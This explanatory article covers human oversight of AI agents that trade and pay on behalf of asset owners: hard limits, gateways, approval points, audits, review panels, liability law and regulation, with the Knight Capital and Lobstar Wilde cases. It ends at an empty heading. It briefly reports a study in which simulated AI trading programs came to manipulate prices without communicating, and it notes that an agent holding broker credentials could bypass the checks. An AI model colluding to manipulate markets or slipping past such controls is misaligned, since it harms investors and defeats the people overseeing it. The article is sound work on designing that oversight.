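# Human oversight of AI agents that manage financial assets

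## What asset-managing AI agents do and where people can intervene

An AI agent is software built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. Some agents can buy and sell investments, pay bills or move cash between accounts on someone else's behalf. They can do this hundreds of times a day, faster than a person can check each step. Human oversight means keeping control of these agents despite their speed, by setting limits in advance, approving or refusing individual transactions, reviewing the agent's actions afterwards, and appointing panels whose decisions the firm behind the agent must carry out.

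A person who manages someone else's money may not do what the owner wants, an old problem that economists study as delegation. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the UK's Financial Policy Committee, made this point about AI agents in a November 2026 speech, which Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that AI lengthens the chain of delegation. A financial institution gives a task to an agent, which relies on another company's model, on outside data and perhaps on other agents. At each link, the action can depart from what the owner of the money permitted.

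### A foundation with $50 million

An invented foundation that holds $50 million and pays scholarships can serve as an example. It is the asset owner, the person or body whose money the agent manages, or for whose benefit someone holds it. Seven part-time trustees govern the foundation, and a finance director handles its daily business. The trustees have hired an investment firm as the operator, which runs the agent and can change it. In other cases, the operator may be a trustee or a group. A bank serves as the custodian, the independent institution that holds the assets and keeps its own record of them. The foundation can check the operator's account of events against this record, which neither the operator nor the agent wrote.

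The agent works under a mandate, a written statement of what it may do with the assets, for what purpose, and how much risk it may take. Here the purpose is to preserve the purchasing power of the capital while paying out $2 million a year. The mandate sets a target of 60% in shares, 35% in bonds and 5% in cash, and allows shares and bonds each to differ from their targets by up to five percentage points. It rules out borrowing and derivatives and allows payments only for scholarships and running costs.

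In a typical month the agent makes 4,000 transactions. About 3,400 are small trades and currency conversions across several hundred holdings, 500 are scholarship instalments of around $300 each, and 100 are invoices and fees. That is about 190 each working day, or one every two and a half minutes over eight hours. The finance director answers the agent's requests for consent and holds the stop control, which halts the agent's activity at once and must be held by someone other than the agent. The others involved are an outside auditor and a three-person review panel, independent of both the foundation and the investment firm.

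### From the mandate to a settled transaction

Suppose share prices have risen. The agent starts from its goal, which the operator wrote into its instructions based on the mandate. It collects market prices, the calendar of payments due, and holdings data from the custodian. It finds $33 million in shares, or 66% of the total, one percentage point above the permitted range. It then plans to sell $3 million of shares in small pieces over the day, put $2.85 million into bonds and keep $150,000 for Friday's scholarships.

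Up to this point the agent has only produced text and numbers. It now makes a tool call, which is a structured message to another program. Here the message goes to the broker's order system and specifies the security, the quantity and the lowest acceptable price. The broker's system checks the account and sends the order to the market. The trade is made when a buyer accepts the order, and at settlement (normally the next business day in US markets) the custodian delivers the shares and receives the cash. The operator's system stores a decision record of the action, which lists its inputs, the permission relied on, the tools used, any approval and the outcome. The agent then reads the new holdings and the cycle begins again.

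Gong notes that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, while a payment instruction changes who owns what. The natural place for a check is therefore the tool call that sends the instruction. After that call, the options for correcting a mistake narrow quickly. A broker can cancel an unfilled order, but reversing a completed trade requires an opposite trade at the current price, and recovering a mistaken payment may depend on the recipient's goodwill.

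Usually nobody can reverse a confirmed transfer on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single institution runs. Groups that keep funds on a blockchain sometimes use a timelock, a program that delays an approved transaction for a fixed time so that someone can cancel it. Many such groups are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which control shared funds through votes and blockchain programs.

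Older software could have done part of the foundation's work that morning. A fixed trading algorithm might follow the rule "if shares exceed 65%, sell down to 60%". Given the same prices, it produces the same orders, so an engineer can test it on past data and know fairly exactly what it will do. A robo-adviser uses a customer's answers to a questionnaire about age, savings and tolerance for loss to assign one of a few model portfolios, then rebalances it by rule.

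An agent can read a university's email about a changed term date, work out that Friday's instalments should be postponed, and adjust its sales to match, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. This flexibility also means that a misleading email can change its plan, and that two runs on the same morning may differ. Such behaviour is harder to validate by tracing how inputs become outputs. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers three roundtables held with banks and insurers in late 2025, records the view that this method was not tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. Several participants wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes.

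Flexibility alone does not make software a financial risk, however. Gong's account of agent-to-agent finance excludes a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations, but may include a simple script with authority over a wallet. It is probably better for anyone overseeing the foundation's money to ask what the software has permission to do before asking how capable it is.

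### How far the use has gone

The most detailed evidence comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. Of 196 responding firms, 105 completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support decisions. At 46% of the firms, agents executed actions within predefined rules, while 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that started and completed actions with little human involvement in real time.

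Productivity and coding agents were the most common types, so the headline figure of 80% mostly reflects assistance. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, or planned to in the coming year. The categories overlap because one firm may run several kinds of agent, and 2% of the 105 firms is only about two firms. Legal 500 notes that the results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

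In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 62% of financial services firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reports. The apparent conflict with the British figures may come largely from how "autonomy" is defined. If it includes executing actions within fixed rules, more than half of the British firms with agents also give them autonomy. Such percentages are hard to interpret without details of which actions the agents may take without asking.

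JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% of respondents were using agents and another 25% were running pilots, with some trading-related activities among the uses, as HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, published in July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

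In March 2026 Santander and Mastercard announced a pilot in which an AI agent went beyond giving advice and completed a payment through the bank's live payment system, within limits and permissions that people had set beforehand. The pilot showed that a regulated bank could process an agent's instruction through its usual systems, but it provided no evidence on how often such an agent would make mistakes over thousands of payments.

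The other case, a contest called Alpha Arena, had far less supervision. In October and November 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without a person approving the orders. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max finished first with a gain of roughly 22%. Four of the six lost money, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than half its stake. Each model had only one account and traded for little more than two weeks, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill, and newer models have since replaced the contestants. For oversight, the ranking matters less than how widely the results varied among models given the same money and task. An owner who looked only at the final balance could not have told whether a gain came from good judgement or a lucky bet with borrowed money.

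### Four places where people can intervene

People can intervene before an agent starts acting, during a transaction, periodically afterwards, and when a dispute arises. These interventions differ in speed, in the resources they require, and in the faults they miss.

Limits set beforehand are the fastest form of intervention. A hard limit is a restriction that a system outside the agent enforces and the agent cannot change. For example, a payment program can reject any payment to an account that is not on the foundation's list of payees. The check takes a fraction of a second and costs almost nothing per transaction, so it can cover all 4,000 transactions. The expense comes from designing the limits and from the legitimate actions that crude limits block. A cap of $1 million on daily sales would have stretched the foundation's $3 million sale over three days and left its shares above their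 60% target until the third.

Limits catch only the problems they were written to check for. If the agent pays a $900 invoice twice, or keeps sending instalments to a student who has left university, limits on payment size and recipient would not detect the error, because each payment is small and goes to an approved account. Agents can also cause harm together while each stays within its own limits. 凤凰网财经 describes a Wharton School study in which simulated AI trading programs could come to manipulate prices without communicating, by repeatedly responding to each other's moves.

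Approval points let a person judge individual transactions. An approval point is a condition under which the agent must wait for a person's consent before it acts. The wait may last minutes if the finance director is at her desk or a weekend if she is not, and the market price can move in the meantime. The labour required is a bigger drawback than the delay. At five minutes each, 4,000 approvals a month would take 333 hours, the work of about two full-time people. At an assumed $80 an hour, that comes to $320,000 a year, or 16% of everything the foundation pays out. If only one transaction in a hundred needs approval, a person can spend fifteen minutes on each and finish in ten hours a month.

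This arithmetic explains why regulators have not required human approval of everything. Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls in proportion to an agent's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output or action, HK01 reports. Reviewers also miss patterns because they see one request at a time, often in the agent's own description. And people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is known as automation bias. An operator can measure how bad the problem is by placing known errors, called seeded faults, among real cases and checking whether reviewers notice them.

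Besides these two, people can use the stop control when a limit has failed and there is no time to review requests one by one. It works immediately, but only if someone notices the problem, and it can leave a task half done. If the finance director had stopped the agent after it sold the shares but before it bought the bonds, the foundation would have held $3 million in unplanned cash.

An audit is slower but can reveal more. It is a periodic examination of the agent's conduct and controls against stated criteria, and it ends in a report. A quarterly auditor can search 12,000 transactions for patterns that no single approval would reveal, such as duplicate invoices or a slow drift towards riskier bonds. Reading 200 decision records at half an hour each takes 100 hours. If 12 of the 12,000 transactions are faulty, a random sample of 200 has only about an 18% chance of including any of them,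 so finding rare errors requires a computer search of the full record. Even a perfect audit happens after the money has moved, and an error from the first week of the quarter may have been repeated for three months by then.

Later checks of this kind also appear to be where practice is weakest. According to DIGIT, 94% of full respondents to the British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but ongoing monitoring, leakage testing and periodic system reviews were each in place at only about half. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems from outside suppliers. An operator that buys its model may be unable to explain the agent's conduct to an auditor, even if it is willing to share its records.

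A good audit can leave open questions about what the mandate means. Suppose the agent has moved the foundation's bond money into the lowest-rated bonds that the mandate's wording allows, because they pay more interest. The agent stayed within its limits, and no transaction was large enough to need consent. The investment firm says that the mandate permits the purchases, but the trustees reply that its purpose was to preserve capital. A review panel, a group of people appointed to decide cases about the agent's conduct or mandate, can settle the matter. Its decision is a binding ruling if the operator must carry it out, and a recommendation if the operator may decline.

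A panel is the slowest of the four. If a case takes six weeks, the agent will make about 5,500 more transactions unless someone restrains it. Three members who each spend three days on the case, at an assumed $1,500 a day, cost $13,500, so the foundation can afford panels for disputes of principle but hardly for a $900 invoice. The panel also depends on others to bring it cases, and it cannot recover money that has already gone.

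Firms have less experience with panels that rule on what an agent has done with a client's money than with limits or approvals. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes the FCA's examples of practice from October 2026, which include a firm with an independent ethics panel, but that panel reviews proposed uses of AI before deployment. A DAO may have no firm to receive a panel's ruling, in which case the ruling takes effect only if the members vote to follow it or if the programs that control the funds already let the panel block a transaction.

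## Who is legally answerable for the agent

Limits, approvals, audits and panels all need someone who is legally answerable for the result, and that is never the AI agent. A legal person is a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. No major legal system counts software as one. If the foundation's agent pays an invoice twice, suing the agent is pointless because it has no money and no standing in court.

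In law, an "agent" is a person who acts for someone else and can commit them to a contract. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, excludes computer programs from that definition. It treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even when the program malfunctions in a way the user did not foresee.

A chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a bereaved passenger wrong information about fares. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The decision does not bind other courts, but most lawyers would expect the same result elsewhere.

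In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that trading programs had made with each other at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, the exchange, had reversed the trades, arguing that B2C2 must have known they were a mistake. No human had been thinking about the trades when they happened, so the court looked at what the programmer had known and intended. It found that the programmer had not known of a mistake and held Quoine liable for the reversal. The court relied on the program being deterministic, so that its output followed from what the programmer wrote. That reasoning fits an AI agent less well, because the person who wrote its instructions may never have imagined the situation the agent faced. It may therefore be unclear whose knowledge counts, but the parties to the contract are still people and firms.

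### Delegating the work and keeping the duty

The foundation's trustees are fiduciaries, people who must act in someone else's interest. They must be loyal to the charity's purposes and take reasonable care of its money. They may hire a professional to invest it, but they cannot delegate everything.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law on how charities invest. Section 5 requires a charity to take reasonable care in selecting an outside manager, setting the scope and terms of the delegation, and periodically reviewing the manager's actions. A charity that meets these conditions is not liable for the manager's decisions. The manager owes the charity a duty to take reasonable care to stay within the terms of the delegation. English law similarly requires trustees who delegate investment under the Trustee Act 2000 to have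 a written agreement and a written policy, and to keep the arrangement under review.

For the foundation, careful selection would include asking how the investment firm tests its agent and who can stop it. The mandate sets the scope. The Act does not specify how often the trustees must review, so they have to choose an interval that suits a manager making 4,000 transactions a month. Meeting once a year to review a page of investment returns would probably not be enough.

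The investment firm cannot escape liability in the same way by passing the work to software. The charity's protection makes sense because the manager has accepted a duty and the charity can sue for a breach, but an AI agent cannot accept a duty. In the United States, the firm would also normally be a fiduciary under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, stated in a 2019 interpretation that this duty includes monitoring over the course of the relationship and that a client cannot waive it altogether. The SEC also requires registered advisers to review their compliance policies at least once a year.

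Suppose the agent borrows $500,000 to buy more shares, which the mandate forbids, and the shares fall. The firm has broken the terms of the delegation and must answer to the foundation for the loss, even if a faulty update from the AI model's supplier was the cause. The firm may have a claim against the supplier, although software contracts commonly cap such claims. If three monthly reports showed the loan and no trustee read them, the trustees could have failed in their own duty of review, and the foundation could lose the Act's protection.

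### Rules that already require oversight

Fiduciary law is broad and often tested only after a loss. Financial regulators have more specific rules. They wrote most of them for older trading software, but the rules also apply to AI agents.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, binds brokers that trade on an exchange or give their customers access to one. In the example, it binds the broker that receives the agent's orders, not the foundation or the investment firm. The broker must have controls that reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, with a narrow exception for customers that are themselves brokers. Its surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades. At least once a year, the broker must review how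 well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker whose software sent a large number of unintended orders in 2012.

The rule protects the market and the broker more than it protects the foundation. The broker checks whether the customer can afford the trade and whether the order looks like an error, but it may never have seen the mandate, so a $3 million sale that breaches the mandate can pass every check.

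In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 applies to investment firms that engage in algorithmic trading. EU law defines this as trading in which a computer decides details such as whether, when or at what price to place an order, with little or no human intervention. An AI agent that plans its own share sales fits this definition. The firm must test an algorithm before deployment, limit the price, value and volume of orders, and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds of an event.

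The firm must also assess itself every year. Its risk staff write a validation report on its trading systems, controls and governance, internal auditors (if the firm has them) examine the report, and senior management approves it. The process includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages or trades from the past six months. The client has no general right to read the result.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named individuals responsible. Each senior manager at a bank, insurer or investment firm has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm must check at least once a year that the manager remains fit for the job. If the firm breaks a regulatory requirement in that manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that he or she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. An executive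 who let an agent trade without asking how anyone could stop it would find it hard to use the software's unpredictability as a defence.

FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises US brokers under the SEC, has issued guidance on AI agents but no separate rule. Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* summarises FINRA's observations of early deployments. FINRA warned that agents may act without meaningful human validation, or exceed their user's authority, if firms do not clearly define and enforce boundaries and approval mechanisms. It also said that agents' actions can be difficult to audit. The binding duty comes from FINRA's existing Rule 3110, which requires a broker to maintain a supervisory system reasonably designed to secure compliance and to review its business at least once a year.

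| Rule or guidance | Who must comply | What they must do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | US brokers with market access | Block orders that exceed limits or look mistaken; keep control of the checks | On every order; annual review and certificate |
| Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Test, limit and monitor trading; be able to cancel all orders | Continuously; annual self-assessment |
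| UK senior managers regime | Senior managers of UK financial firms, and the firms | Take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their area | Continuously; annual fitness check |
| FINRA guidance on agents | US brokers | Apply existing supervision rules to agents | No separate interval; annual business review under Rule 3110 |

None of these requires a person to approve each trade. Neither the SEC rule nor the EU regulation covers the 600 scholarship instalments and invoices the agent pays each month, because these payments are not orders on an exchange.

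Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most business payments through US banks. Under it, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure can generally treat a payment order as the customer's own. So if the agent uses valid credentials to pay the wrong account, the foundation will normally bear the loss first and then have to recover it from the recipient or the investment firm.

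### Why the EU AI Act does not fill the gap

The EU AI Act comes close to imposing a general duty of human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the systems' output and stop them. But portfolio management is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The financial uses listed are assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

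An agent that only invests the foundation's money and pays its bills therefore falls outside Article 14. If the foundation started lending to students in the EU and used the agent to score applicants, that scoring would be a high-risk use. The European Commission can add uses within the areas Annex III already covers, so what counts as high-risk may change.

Even for systems on the list, the duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Someone setting up an asset-managing agent in Europe should look first to the trading rules and to the law of delegation.

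### What the FSB asks of financial firms

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has written more directly about AI agents, but it cannot make binding rules. Its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of 10 June 2026, offered financial institutions a "menu" of 12 practices. The tenth was human oversight suited to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use.

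For agents that carry out financial transactions, particularly with customers' funds, the draft suggested that one or two people approve any transaction above a set value. It also suggested denying agents direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute the payment, and keeping a record of the agents' transactions. Firms were to investigate overseers who always approved what an agent recommended. Even where machines did most of the monitoring, the FSB held institutions and individuals ultimately accountable.

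The final text of 15 October 2026 was firmer on agents than the draft. CNA reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The draft had already mentioned actions that need approval at "appropriate checkpoints", so this is more a change of emphasis than a new idea. It still matters, because a firm with written triggers can later show an auditor whether it followed them. For the foundation, one trigger might be the first payment to any new account, whatever the amount.

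The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now advises firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final text adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts.

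The comparison with employees made some practical sense, because agents need something similar to the identities, access rights and supervisors that staff have. It would not have freed firms from responsibility either, since employers usually answer for what their employees do at work. But an employee can lose a job or face a court, and usually knows without being told not to empty an account to earn slightly more interest. Controls that rely on the threat of punishment or on common sense may fail with software. In its response to the draft, JPMorgan Chase urged firms to focus on the capabilities needed to trace an agent's actions and hold someone accountable for them, even where the controls resemble those for employees.

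The FSB said in the draft that it did not intend to set an international standard or impose a prescriptive approach. Its practices may still matter, because supervisors often draw on such documents when deciding what to ask a bank. In its analysis of the draft, *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden expected the practices to influence supervision and advised firms to compare their own governance with them.

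A decent argument against detailed rules is that an approval threshold of $10,000 might suit the foundation but would halt a large bank's payments department. The final guidance seems to reflect this, since it calls for firms to have triggers but lets them choose their own.

MSP Advisory, a consultancy, objected that the draft kept institutions accountable, even for AI that others had built, without settling which named individuals were accountable. This is slightly unfair, because the draft did advise firms to document the staff responsible at each stage of a system's life. But it left the choice of those people, and any consequence for them, to the firm and to national law.

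### The UK: existing rules and worked examples

The UK already has a regime for naming accountable individuals, and its regulators have chosen to rely on it. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the FCA did not intend to introduce prescriptive AI rules (BCLP, *AI regulation in financial services*, 2025).

Firms have found this approach flexible but vague. UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banking and payments, said it was unclear how existing principles apply to AI agents, particularly on liability. In *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, TheCityUK asked for clarity on how the senior managers regime applies to specific uses, especially where the supply chain includes unregulated technology companies. Some of its members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted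 clarification only where there was evidence of a defined problem.

The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026, which covered retail finance (services for ordinary consumers), did not recommend a separate AI regime, according to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) notes that the senior managers regime will stay as it is, and so will the Consumer Duty, the FCA's requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers. But the law firm expects clarification of how both apply to autonomous AI. Freshfields (2026) reads much of the review as preparation for a time when customers delegate to AI instead of getting help from it, which makes accountability and redress considerably more complex.

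The FCA also agreed to review, within three to six months, which activities need its authorisation (its perimeter). This review could matter more than any new guidance on oversight, because the FCA may have no senior manager to pursue if an unauthorised company's general-purpose AI tool gives someone bad investment advice. The Paypers reports that only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse after acting on advice from such tools.

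The FCA published 20 short case studies of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) stresses that they are illustrative. The case studies cover tools that a firm buys as well as those it builds, so an investment firm cannot leave responsibility for a purchased agent to its supplier.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports the FCA's finding that when firms deployed AI before deciding who was in charge of it, staff had no clear way to escalate emerging risks or challenge a decision. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Good practice included senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand the AI risks in their own areas and seeking expertise where they lacked it. This helps indicate what the legal test of "reasonable steps"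 may require, although following good practice does not guarantee that a manager will avoid a penalty.

More specific expectations for agents may follow. According to The Paypers, the FCA plans to work with other regulators, industry and AI developers on a framework for agentic finance that will cover agents' identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and the execution of transactions. The FCA also expects firms to report significant AI failures and near-misses.

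### When there may be no operator

All of these rules assume there is a firm, a trustee or a manager whom a regulator can find. A DAO may have none of them. For example, the foundation's $50 million might instead belong to a DAO in which two thousand people hold voting tokens. A majority of the votes cast gave an AI agent control of a blockchain wallet. A volunteer programmer maintains the agent's instructions. Five people, some known only by pseudonyms, hold the keys that can pause the wallet.

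If the agent loses $10 million, each party has a plausible excuse. The programmer never owned the funds, the keyholders never chose the trades, and most of the voters never saw the instructions. If the operator is whoever runs the agent and can change it, the programmer is the first candidate, but the voters could have replaced the programmer and the keyholders could have stopped the agent.

US courts have tended to look for a group of people behind the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 over an unregistered trading platform. A federal court in California accepted that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the regulator could sue, and in 2023 ordered it to pay a penalty of about $644,000. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO, so the court never heard a full argument for its side.

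Private claims may be more worrying for members. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), users sued after a hacker stole about $55 million from a DAO's trading system. The court let their negligence claim proceed on the theory that holders of voting tokens were partners in a general partnership, where each partner can be personally liable for all of the partnership's debts. Another court in California took a similar view in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) and allowed claims to continue against three investment firms that had allegedly taken part in governance. Both were early rulings on whether the allegations could support a claim, so they do not settle who must pay.

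If this partnership theory holds, a person with $50 of tokens could in principle face a claim for the whole loss, while the programmer who ran the agent might own no tokens and not be a partner. That seems a poor match between control and liability. The theory also gives members a reason to avoid taking part in oversight, since voting on the agent's limits could be evidence that they helped run the business.

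A DAO can reduce the problem by forming a legal entity before it gives an agent any money. Since July 2024, Wyoming has allowed groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose to organise as a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. The association can own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members. It can also appoint administrators, whom an auditor or a panel can contact. The administrators can carry out a decision only if they hold the keys or the programs controlling the wallet allow them to intervene.

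## Setting limits, approval points and a stop control

The people accountable for an agent can restrain it only through systems that can refuse instructions it issues, and someone has to build those systems before the agent gets access to any money. This means turning the mandate into hard limits, enforcing them outside the agent, deciding which actions need a person's approval, and naming who can stop the agent.

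### From the mandate to hard limits

Trustees write a mandate for people to read, so it can include aims, such as preserving purchasing power, that a payment program cannot test a transaction against. The finance director and the investment firm therefore have to go through the foundation's mandate and set a limit for each risk, as a number or a list that a computer can check. They might choose the limits below. The order gateway in the table is a program that every order must pass through on its way to the broker.

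| Type of limit | Limit for the foundation | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Only shares, bonds and currencies on an approved list; no borrowing or derivatives | Broker |
| Counterparties | Trades through one broker; payments only to listed accounts | Broker and bank |
| Size | $250,000 per trade; $10,000 per payment | Gateway and bank |
| Total exposure | Shares 55–65% of the fund, bonds 30–40%; at most $1 million in any one company | Gateway |
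| Loss | No further trades if the fund falls $250,000 behind its target mix in a day | Gateway |
| Rate of activity | Trades of $300,000 in any 15 minutes and $7 million a day; payments of $200,000 a month | Gateway and bank |

The limit on total exposure has to allow for price changes, which can cause a breach without any action by the agent. When rising share prices took the foundation to 66% in shares, a program that rejected every trade while the fund was outside its permitted range would have blocked the sale that brought it back. The program should reject only trades that make the breach worse.

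Loss limits have a similar problem, because a fund can lose money even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If share prices fall 5%, a fund with $30 million in shares loses $1.5 million. A limit on the raw loss would halt the agent on every bad day in the market, possibly just when it needs to rebalance. Comparing the fund's return with that of its target mix removes most of the market's effect and leaves the effect of the agent's decisions.

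Limits on single transactions are easy to get around, even unintentionally. Suppose the agent splits its $3 million share sale into 200 orders of $15,000, a normal way to avoid pushing the price down. Every order would pass a $25,000 limit, although together they are the largest decision of the month. A cumulative cap limits the total value of the agent's transactions over a day or a month, or with one recipient.

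The foundation's 500 scholarship instalments come to $150,000 a month, and invoices and fees bring its total payments to about $167,000, so a monthly cap of $200,000 leaves some room for an expensive month. A further cap of $300 per student for each instalment date would block a second payment to the same student. The total checked against a trading cap must include orders that the broker has not yet filled. It must also cover every copy of the agent, because two copies with separate allowances of $7 million a day can trade $14 million between them.

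An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde had no such cap. Its owner, Nik Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, says in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he gave it a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and gave it 5% of the supply, or 52 million tokens. In February 2026 a user asked the agent for about $320, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token, checked its balance, mistook the entire 52 million for its new purchase and sent them all.

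The agent's session had crashed earlier that day, and Pash had started a new one. The agent used the old transcripts to recover its habit of making small gifts, but it did not recover the fact that it already held a large stock of tokens. Pash concluded that nobody had attacked the agent.

Estimates of the tokens' value differ. Pash put it at roughly $450,000. *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, gives $441,000, while the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog gives about $250,000. These are all paper values, and according to *the 450000 lesson no one asked for*, a blog post by the company Edge & Node, the recipient sold almost immediately and got only around $40,000 before buyers ran out. Pash's account is also hard to verify in full, and he had some interest in publicity because trading in the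 token earned fees for the agent's wallet.

A $500 limit on any transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have blocked this one if it had covered the tokens from strangers and valued them at an outside price. A limit that protected only the $50,000 Pash had deposited would not have stopped it.

### Enforcing the limits outside the agent

The operator can write "never borrow" in the agent's instructions, but the agent may misread this or follow a contrary instruction in an email. To make it a hard limit, the operator must keep the credentials that the broker or bank accepts in a separate program, called a gateway. The agent sends its order to the gateway, which checks the order against the limits and either rejects it or signs it and passes it on. If the agent also has the broker's password, it can bypass the gateway.

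The gateway should take prices from the market and holdings from the custodian, because an agent that has miscounted its holdings, as Lobstar Wilde did, will give the gateway the wrong total. If the investment firm runs both the agent and the gateway, the firm can change the gateway's limits. The foundation should therefore place its most important limits at the bank and the broker, and require the finance director's signature to raise them.

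Aave, a lending service that runs on blockchain programs under a DAO's control, uses a similar arrangement for its risk settings, such as how much users may borrow. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents*, a proposal from two companies that worked for the DAO, describes blockchain programs that check whether a new setting falls within a permitted range and whether enough time has passed since the last change. Each automated agent gets only the permissions its task requires, and the DAO can still reject updates. *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)* applies the same kind of checks to updates that people submit by hand. This seems sensible, since people can enter wrong numbers too.

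In 2012, the US broker Knight Capital had limits but had not connected them to anything that could block an order. Its trading software used no AI. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes the failure in detail.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its customers' orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and did not retest the old code.

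On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code, and the server kept trading long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails to a group of employees, with an error message that named the old code. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them. Sending a warning to a group is risky because each member can assume that someone else will deal with it. It would have been better to make one person responsible for answering each warning, and to stop the server from trading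 until that person had answered.

The account that collected the unexplained trades had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, could not block orders and gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy.

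An automatic block at $2 million, placed where Knight's orders left for the exchanges, would have caught the fault almost immediately. SEC Rule 15c3-5 already required Knight to have such blocks. A program that compared the orders leaving the server with those entering it would also have caught it. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, a small sum compared with its trading loss.

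### When a limit contributes to the damage

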